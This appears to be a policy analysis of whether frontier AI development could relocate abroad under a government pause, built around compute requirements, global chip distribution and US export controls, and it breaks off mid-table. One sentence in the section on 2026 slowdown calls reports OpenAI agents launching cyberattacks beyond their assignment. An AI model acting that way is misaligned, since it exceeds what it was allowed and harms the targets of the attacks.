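# Could halted frontier AI work move abroad? Computing power as the limit on relocation

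## What would have to move if a country halted frontier AI work?

Frontier AI work means developing AI models at least as capable as the best existing ones. A handful of companies do most of it, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American. These companies train a model by using computers to repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. Training takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which comes from thousands of specialised chips in data centers.

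A pause is a binding government halt or cap on frontier AI work. People who want one mostly fear that AI systems will escape human control, or that criminals and hostile states will misuse them, before anyone knows how to prevent it. Opponents often reply that a pause would achieve little because the work would continue abroad. Researchers can move, many governments would like an AI industry, and a laboratory that closed in San Francisco might reopen in Abu Dhabi. The strength of this objection depends a good deal on computing power. Researchers could leave in weeks, but they would need a very large number of chips to continue their work, and it is not obvious that they could get them.

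No government has ordered a pause, so evidence about what would happen after one has to come from current law, data on chips and data centers, and precedents in related fields.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In September 2026, leaders within the AI industry called for a slower pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his view had hardened because AI systems had begun helping to build their own successors and a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had launched cyberattacks that went beyond their assignment. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and eventually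 coordination with authoritarian governments, but he did not propose a halt. According to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all said they supported some kind of slowdown, though they had no common plan for one.

President Trump rejected the proposal and called the warnings a hoax. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes his reason: "Whoever wins AI, wins." Chinese state media saw the proposal as an American strategy of containment, and European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, wanted a stronger measure than Amodei did. NPR describes her plan as a negotiated freeze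 with China that would stop the training and release of new models until both governments could ensure that AI cannot overtake human control. In September, Trump instead reached an accord with the heads of the largest AI companies. Its measures are largely voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

The November elections then gave Democrats both houses of the next Congress, and several bills now come close to a pause. One, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The draft SAFE AI Act would let federal regulators limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or the inputs it uses. Hashim,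 Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate it the strongest of three serious bills but criticize it because most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million for each day of defiance. That bill covers only systems that a company offers to third parties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A company that may keep training in private has much less reason to move abroad than one that must stop.

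None of these bills is law, and the president can veto any of them. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count 56 Democratic senators and at least 259 Democratic representatives, so even a united party would need 11 more senators and about 30 more representatives.

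On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he asked Congress to let the government halt development of any model that has become too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for a new model by at least six weeks. This is a voluntary pause, which the company can end when it likes. In the same week, AP reports, a group named Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier AI development. As of early December 2026, no government had ordered such a halt.

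### What a frontier laboratory consists of

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI, with skilled people to combine them. A working laboratory also has trained models, money and a supply of electricity. Some of these are far easier to move across a border than others.

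Model weights, the numbers set during training, are the easiest thing to move. Whoever holds them can run the model without training it again. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying leaves the original in place, so seizing one copy doesn't remove the others. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. Code and training data can be copied in the same way, and a newcomer can buy some of the data. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice tasks, which vendors often sell more widely and for far less some months later. Money can be moved by bank transfer, though investors may hesitate to fund a company whose home government has just forbidden its main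 business.

Some of the know-how is in code and published papers. The rest is in the heads of people who know which experiments failed and how to keep a training run going on thousands of chips, and it moves with them. They would need visas, homes and schools, and many would refuse to go, but a single airliner can carry several hundred of them. A few good researchers can also achieve a lot without extra hardware. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had.

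With chips the picture changes. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can control compute when they can hardly control the other inputs:

- A large training run often needs thousands of chips in one data center and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it.
- A chip is a physical object, and its holder can keep other people from using it.
- Computing power is easy to measure and report.
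- Very few firms supply the chips. A small number of companies dominate their design, their fabrication, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

The building and its power supply are even harder to move. A company could fly its chips abroad if the authorities let it, but it could not do the same with a substation or a cooling plant, and the chips are useless without power and cooling.

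The paper argues for governing AI through compute, and it acknowledges that its focus on deep learning, the branch of AI that uses the most compute, biases it towards finding compute important. Physical possession of chips also isn't essential, because a researcher in one country can rent chips in another and use them over a network without moving any hardware. A departing team therefore needs only the use of a large cluster, whether bought, brought or rented, with chips linked closely enough to work on one training run.

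### Relocation and substitution

Leakage is the part of the halted work that goes on elsewhere because of the pause. The term comes from climate policy, where carbon leakage is the rise in emissions abroad that follows when one country restricts its own. AI work can leak through relocation, when the halted people or firms move, or through substitution, when rivals already abroad fill the gap, for instance by winning the customers, investors and recruits that the halted firms lose.

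Leakage includes only the extra work done abroad because of the pause. If a Chinese laboratory trains a model next year that it would have trained anyway, that model is not leakage, even if it worries the US government. The halted country may still fall behind, and a government deciding whether to pause will care about that too, but that loss requires a separate calculation.

Foreign labs could replace halted work without any researchers moving abroad. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He objects to an industry-wide freeze, NPR reports, because it would keep that gap in place. His objection assumes that the freeze would also bind his institute. If a pause bound only American companies, a foreign rival in the same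 position could make up the six months without hiring any Americans.

Rivals may gain less than this suggests. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers progress partly by following American ones closely, including by training on the output of American models, so slowing the American developers would also slow the Chinese ones. That argument concerns delayed releases and limits on inputs, and a complete halt might have different effects. Once foreign developers caught up, they would have nobody left to follow, but they could still advance on their own as fast as their compute allowed.

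A government that wants its pause to hold needs different tools for relocation and substitution. It can contest relocation at its own border by refusing licences or freezing assets. Substitution involves no move across the border, so the government can act only on the supply of chips and knowledge to rivals.

### Who leaves, and from which jurisdiction

A researcher who moves abroad takes little besides know-how. The model weights and code belong to her employer, and copying them would usually be theft. But she may not need her own cluster, because she can join a laboratory abroad that already has one. Her work there then depends on how much compute the laboratory can spare.

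A new company founded by such people has a harder start. It may have talent and willing investors, but it has no weights, code base or chips, and it must find a whole cluster before it can train a frontier model.

An existing company that leaves with its assets starts far ahead of the other two. It owns its weights and code, has revenue, and may already have contracts for data centers abroad. It is also the easiest of the three to stop, because its offices, bank accounts, executives and most of its chips are likely to be within reach of the government imposing the pause.

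How much any of them would lose by moving depends on the paused jurisdiction, meaning the country, bloc or state whose law imposes the halt. It could be a state such as California, the home of OpenAI and Anthropic. Lau and colleagues think that states may move faster than Congress, and according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three main federal bills would override stronger state laws. But a Californian pause would leave nearly all American compute available in other states. Staff could drive to Nevada without a visa and log in to the same data centers as before. Export controls, which require government permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, would not apply, because they are federal and do not govern moves between states. California could try to forbid any company that sells there from training frontier models anywhere, but that would be a much more ambitious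 law, and the companies would surely fight it in court.

A pause by the European Union would have a similar weakness on a larger scale. Europeans who wanted to continue the work could take jobs in the United States, which has plentiful compute and is outside the reach of EU law. The EU has some control over the chip supply chain because the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Withholding those machines would slow the production of new chips but would not affect chips already running in American data centers.

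A pause by the United States would be different because the same government controls most exports of advanced AI chips, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. Washington could halt the work at home and refuse chips to whichever country the departing developers chose. In June 2026, Garekar reports, the White House used export-control law to ban two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks over fears that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It relied on that law because no AI-specific safety law existed. Trump's executive order of the same month did not fill the gap, since it expressly authorises no mandatory licensing of new models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The June ban is the nearest thing to a precedent for an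 American pause, but it only briefly restricted two finished models from one company and did not stop the development of new ones.

An American pause would not necessarily bring strict export controls with it, because the two are separate decisions. If Congress enacted a pause over a veto, BIS would still answer to a president who had opposed it. Lau and colleagues describe criticism from both parties of how his administration has policed chip sales to China. An export licence also governs only chips that have not yet left the country, and many are already abroad.

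Relocation would be hardest if the United States and its allies paused together. Developers could no longer move frontier work to Canada, Britain or Japan, and if the group included Taiwan and the Netherlands, it would cover the places that make the leading chips and the machines used to produce them. Developers who wanted to leave would then have to look mainly to the Gulf states, which rely on American chips, or to China, whose access to those chips American export controls are meant to limit.

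## How much computing power would a relocated team need?

Whether the Gulf states or China could host a relocated laboratory depends on how many chips it would need. The chips needed for a single training run are the easiest to estimate, but a single run is a small part of a frontier laboratory's chip use.

### One training run, worked through

Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. The largest run with a detailed public estimate produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and still listed no larger one in July 2026. Some developer has probably completed a larger run since Grok 4, but the makers of the leading 2026 models keep their training details secret, so outsiders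 can only roughly guess how much computing those models took.

The usual yardstick for chips is Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No cluster sustains that rate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A reasonable assumption is 40% of the peak, the figure that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of AI progress, also uses. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so:

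- One H100 supplies 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days.
- The run needs 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.1 × 10²¹ ≈ 160,000 H100s.

Using xAI's public statements, Epoch AI arrives at a lower estimate of 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4, or about 114,000 chips running for 90 days. The two estimates agree only if xAI's chips averaged about 56% of their peak instead of 40%. Epoch AI warns that xAI's statements are often vague, so neither estimate is exact.

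An H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). At that rate, 160,000 chips need about 230 megawatts (MW) for the computing equipment alone. Cooling and power conversion typically add 20% to 40%, bringing the facility's total to about 280 to 330 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

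At an assumed round price of $30,000 per H100, the chips would cost $4.8 billion, not including the network and the building. Renting them for a 90-day run would cost far less, about $700 million at $2 per chip-hour, which is near the middle of the range Epoch AI used for Grok 4. Rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which would raise the rental cost to about $900 million. Buying is cheaper than renting only if the team can keep its chips busy for well over a year.

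The number of chips also changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Same run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Chips | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, 90 days, 40% of peak | 160,000 | 230 MW |
| H100s, 90 days, 20% of peak | 320,000 | 470 MW |
| H100s, nine months, 40% of peak | 54,000 | 78 MW |
| GB200s, 90 days, 40% of peak | 64,000 | 130 MW |
| GB200s, nine months, 40% of peak | 21,000 | 44 MW |

The GB200, a newer Nvidia chip, has the computing power of about two and a half H100s but draws less than one and a half times as much electricity as one H100. Nine months is roughly the longest training run that makes economic sense. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a team planning a longer run would do better to start later with better ones, as Epoch AI explains. A team that cannot get more chips might train for longer anyway and accept that its model will be dated by the time it is finished.

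A rate of 20% is plausible for a team with inferior hardware. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. But an H100 can perform about twice as many operations a second in lower-precision, 8-bit arithmetic, so a team that can train that way might need only half as many chips.

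In the most favourable case in the table, the team needs 21,000 chips, or about 54,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing power). Epoch AI lists more than thirty data centers at least that large. A patient team with access to newer chips could therefore repeat the Grok 4 run in a fairly ordinary modern data center, if it already knew exactly what to run.

### What the final run leaves out

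A laboratory usually doesn't know in advance which design will work. Before it commits months of a large cluster to one, it tries many at smaller scales, and most of them fail. It also uses existing models to write synthetic data, which is artificial training material for the next model, and trains some models it never releases.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Both figures are based on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research cost for 2024 to $2 billion.

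It then estimated the cost of the final runs of the released models. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it multiplied 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and by $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For the other models, it estimated the FLOP and converted them into dollars. The final runs came to about $500 million in total, or a tenth of the R&D total. That fraction could be off by a fair amount, because the investor documents dated from September 2024 and included a forecast for the last quarter, and the length of the write-off period is a guess.

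Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, whose stock-market filings disclose their spending on R&D compute. Final training runs took 12% of that spending at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Shares of computing operations would differ, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Spending is the better measure for a team that must find chips, because the team still needs the chips that sit idle between experiments.

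In the Grok 4 example, OpenAI's proportion implies a fleet equal to about 410,000 H100s running all year, and MiniMax's implies about 175,000. A relocated team might come closer to MiniMax's figure, because followers can skip experiments that the leaders have already done, and people who have worked at a leading laboratory remember many of the results. But the evidence for this saving is thin, since Z.ai is also a follower and its proportion looks similar to OpenAI's.

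A developer that uses less compute for its final training run may still need more compute overall. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are counted. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Reinforcement learning also increases the number of chips needed. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards its successes. Generating the many attempts uses less of each chip's capacity than ordinary training does, and Denain and Wu assume that chips reach at most about 20% of their peak speed during this stage. If a fifth of the operations in the Grok 4 example were reinforcement learning at 10% of peak and the rest ran at 40%, the team would need about 260,000 H100s instead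 of 160,000.

A relocated team would need less compute if it stopped serving customers. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and this took about half of its compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The share is smaller at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. If a company with these figures moved abroad and stopped serving customers, it would save perhaps a quarter of its compute but lose $16.3 billion in revenue, nearly twice its compute bill, so it could not continue for long without funding from a government or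 a very rich investor.

### How much the leading laboratories use

Epoch AI's median estimates of computing power for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. These totals cover research, training and serving users. The OpenAI estimate is among the better supported, because the company disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity and a separate calculation from its cloud bill gives nearly the same result. The Anthropic estimate relies on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote about it for OpenAI's own investors.

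These fleets have grown since. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year.

### Three levels of ambition

The computing power a relocated team would need depends on what it wants to build. The ranges below are rough estimates based on the figures above. They assume GB200 chips and exclude the computing power needed to serve customers.

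| Aim | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a model about a year old | 50,000–150,000 | 40–125 MW |
| Match today's best | 500,000–1 million | 400–850 MW |
| Push past it at the recent pace | 3 million or more | 2,500 MW or more |

**Rebuilding a year-old model.** Among models from mid-2025, Grok 4 would take the 160,000 H100s worked out above. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 would take about 48,000 H100s for 90 days, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Methods have improved since, so matching either model should take less computing power, which could leave some for experiments. Far fewer chips might be enough. At $2 per chip-hour, the yearly R&D compute budgets of MiniMax ($141 million) and Z.ai ($216 million) would rent only 8,000 to 12,000 H100s. However, both companies trail the leaders, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million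 exchanges from Claude to train on. A company that left with its model weights could skip this level.

A relocated team would need an estimated 500,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents to match today's best models. This range is based on the computing power OpenAI and Anthropic used to develop many of the models now in use. The half of OpenAI's fleet that did R&D came to about 870,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use in early 2026 was enough to rent between 525,000 and 680,000 H100s around the clock, at $2 to $2.60 an hour each. Renting 500,000 to 1 million H100s for a year would cost about $9 billion to $23 billion. A team that knew in advance which experiments to skip could manage with fewer chips, but nobody has shown how many fewer.

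Forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May imply that OpenAI and Anthropic would each roughly quadruple their computing power during 2026, to about 7 million and 5 million H100-equivalents respectively by the end of the year. Each company would have perhaps 3 million or more for R&D. Anyone who wanted to keep advancing AI at the pace of recent years would need a fleet of that size, and a much larger one a year later.

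A pause would weaken that last requirement, because it would stop the companies that set the pace. A relocated team would then be competing with whoever was still free to work, and if no one else was close, it could slowly move past the frozen frontier with the fleet it had. Epoch AI notes that companies can still research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. A government that wanted its pause to prevent even slow progress abroad would therefore have to worry about mid-sized fleets too.

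### Compared with the largest single site

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Tennessee, had about 946 MW of IT power in September 2026, more than any other AI site at the time. By November, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had overtaken it with 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that Colossus 2 still had more computing power, which a projection for July put at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A relocated team would need between a twentieth and a seventh of that computing power to rebuild a year-old model, and between half and nearly all of it to match the best current model. Improving on the best model at the recent pace would take about three sites like Colossus 2.

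A team could spread some of those chips across several smaller data centers to run experiments and generate synthetic data, but the final training run, as companies usually do it, needs chips close together. The size of that run for today's best models is a guess. If the largest runs have kept growing about fivefold a year, as they have since 2020, one from mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would have required about 800,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. The largest single site at the start of the year had about 470,000, enough for roughly 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at the 16-bit rate. To match such a run in three months, a host would need at least one site with several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, or about a third as many if the run could take nine months.

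## Where are the world's AI chips, and who controls them?

Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. All other countries combined have about 18%.

The American share of new computing power is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter's account of the same data, puts it at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received nearly a fifth of the chips by number, but many were weaker models, so they supplied less than a tenth of the computing power. In the first half of 2026, China and all the other possible hosts together received only 22% of the new computing power.

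### How customs records yield national shares

The estimate relies mainly on customs records. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, which is the last stage of manufacture. An analyst can therefore start with Taiwan's exports, follow the chips through the countries that build them into servers, and assign the computing power to the country where they end up. Chips that China makes and keeps never cross a border, so the analyst has to count them from production data.

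Southeast Asia only assembles or passes on many of the chips it receives, so counting chips by their first destination would overstate how many stay there. Taiwan exported $27.5 billion of goods to the United States in September 2026 and $18.9 billion to Southeast Asia, according to The Standard's *Taiwan says exports hit record in September on AI demand* (2026). Those figures cover all goods, though AI hardware drove the growth.

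Customs headings are also broad. Heading 8471 covers everything from cheap laptops to Nvidia's most expensive AI servers, and Taiwan's trade office publishes figures only for the heading as a whole, as TrendForce (2025) points out. Two countries may classify the same shipment differently. In July 2025, the United States recorded $8.9 billion of imports from Taiwan under the subheading that includes AI servers, while Taiwan recorded $3.9 billion of exports, according to data in the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*. Across the three subheadings that the Federal Reserve treats as AI-related, the two countries' totals were within 3% of each other that month, though the gap was wider in most other months.

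Chip trade figures omit chips that arrive inside other products and count some shipments twice. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that domestic production and recorded chip imports account for only about half of the chips Americans use. The United Nations treats Hong Kong and China as separate customs areas, so a chip shipped to one and then on to the other is counted twice in world exports.

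Smuggling is the biggest problem for the estimate of China's share. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An analyst using the Malaysian records would count most of those servers as still in Malaysia. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If the customs estimate missed all of them, its figure for China's share would be about three percentage points too low, and its figure for the other countries' combined share about three points too high.

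### An older count and a misleading ranking

Before the customs-based estimate, Epoch AI had approached the question by listing known clusters one at a time. Federal Reserve staff later added up the clusters on that list.

| Estimate | Period | United States | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs records | 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Cluster list, Epoch AI | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
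| Cluster list, Federal Reserve data | July 2025 | 69% | 18% | 14% |

The two methods have little in common, so their rough agreement on the American share is reassuring. Their estimates for China differ more. Part of that difference may reflect a real change, since the United States has taken most of the new supply since mid-2025, but the cluster list is also incomplete. According to the Federal Reserve, it covers only 10% to 20% of the world's computing power and gives a lower bound for China.

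The list still gives a rough idea of how much computing power other countries have. In July 2025 it contained about 85,000 H100-equivalents in the European Union and 197,000 in the rest of the world outside the United States and China. If it covered 10% to 20% of the chips in those places too, the EU had between 420,000 and 850,000 H100-equivalents, and the remaining countries had between 1 and 2 million.

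The same list is the source of an often-repeated ranking that puts the United Arab Emirates second in the world. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives the UAE 23.1 million H100-equivalents. That can't be a count of installed chips, because the world total passed 15 million only in data published in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The ranking also gives the UAE about 188,000 chips, so each would have to equal more than 120 H100s, while a GB200 equals about two and a half.

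The ranking adds planned sites to existing ones. A single entry in the Epoch AI list, the second phase of a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030, accounts for 20 million of the UAE's total, and the list describes even that number as a very rough estimate from the site's stated power capacity and completion year. Another 2.5 million come from a project that is part of the same campus, so the ranking probably counts some chips twice. Other countries' totals shrink in the same way once the largest planned sites are removed:

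| Country | H100-equivalents in the ranking | Largest planned sites | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 23.1 million | 22.5 million | 0.6 million |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 7.1 million | about 0.1 million |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million | under 0.1 million |
| France | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | under 0.1 million |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million | about 0.1 million |

Some of the remainder may also be planned. But the list omits most of the world's chips, so a country's real stock could be several times larger than its listed clusters. The ranking puts the United Kingdom at 120,000, Finland at 72,000 and Germany at 51,000. China is seventh, behind India, and its total of 400,000 is close to the Federal Reserve figure for its existing clusters. The ranking therefore compares what China had in 2025 with what other countries hoped to have by about 2030.

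### Location, ownership, use and jurisdiction

A country can have many chips on its soil without owning them, using them or having the final say over them. Suppose Microsoft owns the chips in a data center in Sweden and rents them to OpenAI. The Swedish government can enforce its laws in the building, but both companies are American, so the American government can give them orders.

American companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Adding the median smuggling estimate would raise their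 share to 8–9%, close to the customs figure for China.

The hyperscalers' 71% and the 72% that has gone to the United States cover different sets of chips. Other American companies, such as SpaceXAI and the cloud company CoreWeave, also own chips at home, and the hyperscalers own some abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes foreign data centers as fairly common for the American hyperscalers but does not estimate their computing power. The totals give a loose upper limit: about a quarter of the hyperscalers' chips would be abroad if they had none in China and owned every chip in other foreign countries. The true share is probably lower, since other companies own chips in those countries too. But a large part of the foreign supply could still belong to companies that have to obey the US government.

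Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. Google DeepMind was using about 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a third of what Google owned. The rest ran Google's other products or served cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these rented chips supply about a fifth of China's computing power. The customs estimate counts a Malaysian data center's chips towards Malaysia even if its customers are Chinese, but a relocated team would have to compete with those customers for the chips.

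Jurisdiction is harder to measure than the other three. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) covers 47 countries and territories and separates the activities of companies headquartered in a country from those that take place on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position for its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's headquarters nor activity on a country's territory establishes government control by itself.

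The host government can inspect a data center, cut off its power or seize its equipment. The owner's home government can fine the company or prosecute its executives. If the two governments gave opposite orders, a company with most of its business in the United States would probably obey the US government, but the host government would still have physical control of the data center.

The United States can also put pressure on foreign owners because they need American chips. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to get a licence before they send chips to a foreign data center where Chinese companies can use more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. It applies even if the data center's owner is not American, though ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. The rule is aimed at China and would not stop an American team from renting abroad. But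 it shows that the United States can set conditions on who uses a foreign data center, provided the owner wants more American chips.

To enforce such conditions, officials need to know where the chips are. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American controls. She reports that American policymakers are increasingly interested in methods that would let regulators check a chip's location.

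### Would the foreign chips be enough?

Repeating the Grok 4 training run in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the world's total at the end of 2025, the total was about 20 million. The 18% outside the United States and China would then be 3.6 million, and the run would need 4.4% of those chips.

The world total is for the end of 2025, while the 18% share covers deliveries from 2022 to June 2026. But the answer does not change much under other reasonable assumptions. If smuggling has moved three percentage points from the other countries to China, the run needs 5.3% of the chips left in those countries. With the 14% share from the July 2025 cluster data, it needs 5.7%. Scaling up the cluster list gives the lowest estimate of chips outside the United States and China, 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025, and the run would still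 take only 11% of them.

The foreign supply is growing, but the largest training runs have been growing faster. Computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's stock grew at the same rate, it reached about 32 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, with some 5.7 million outside the United States and China. A leading run at that time may have needed 800,000 for 90 days, or 14% of the foreign stock. To match today's best models, experiments included, a laboratory would need between 9% and 18% of the foreign stock all year, and it would need more than half to keep advancing at the recent pace.

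Enough chips exist abroad for a single training run, and probably for a whole laboratory, but they all have owners and most are already in use. The rise in rental prices in early 2026 suggests that few chips were idle. A relocated team would have to outbid existing customers, wait for their contracts to end, or find a government willing to displace them.

The team would also need a single large cluster for its final run. Together, the EU clusters on the 2025 list had only about half the computing power needed to repeat the Grok 4 run in 90 days. That list was incomplete, and larger sites have opened since, but a total of 3.6 million doesn't show how many foreign sites are large enough.

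The owner of such a site would also have to accept the team as a customer. An American hyperscaler would have little reason to defy its own government for one customer, and a foreign owner might worry about losing future shipments of American chips.

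## Could a new laboratory abroad buy the chips it needs?

A team that owned its chips would not need to find anyone willing to rent to it. Suppose former researchers from San Francisco start a company in France and order 64,000 GB200s, enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in 90 days. Nvidia, which designs the chips, is an American company, so the US government can forbid the sale. American law also covers an order for finished servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, even though buyer and seller would both be foreign and the goods would travel from Taiwan to France without passing through the United States.

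### How American law follows a chip from Taiwan

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods leaving the United States and some goods that foreigners make with American technology. Under the foreign direct product rule, the regulations cover an AI chip made abroad if the chip, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, is the direct product of certain American software or know-how. Nearly all advanced chips meet this test, because their designers use American design software and the factories in Taiwan use American machines.

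American law still applies to the chip after the factory sells it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip covered by the rule stays covered when a foreign company builds it into a server. A later sale across a border counts as a "reexport", and a sale within one country counts as an "in-country transfer". BIS can require a licence for either.

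BIS can't make arrests in Taiwan, but it can put a foreign company on the Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to receive American goods. A chip factory that could no longer get American machines, spare parts and software could not make leading chips for long, so Taiwanese manufacturers have a strong reason to obey BIS.

The US government can therefore require a licence for the French order. Whether it does depends on where the chips are going, where the buyer is headquartered and, since November 2026, who will use the data center.

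### Who needs a licence in December 2026

| Destination of the chips | Buyer's headquarters | Licence |
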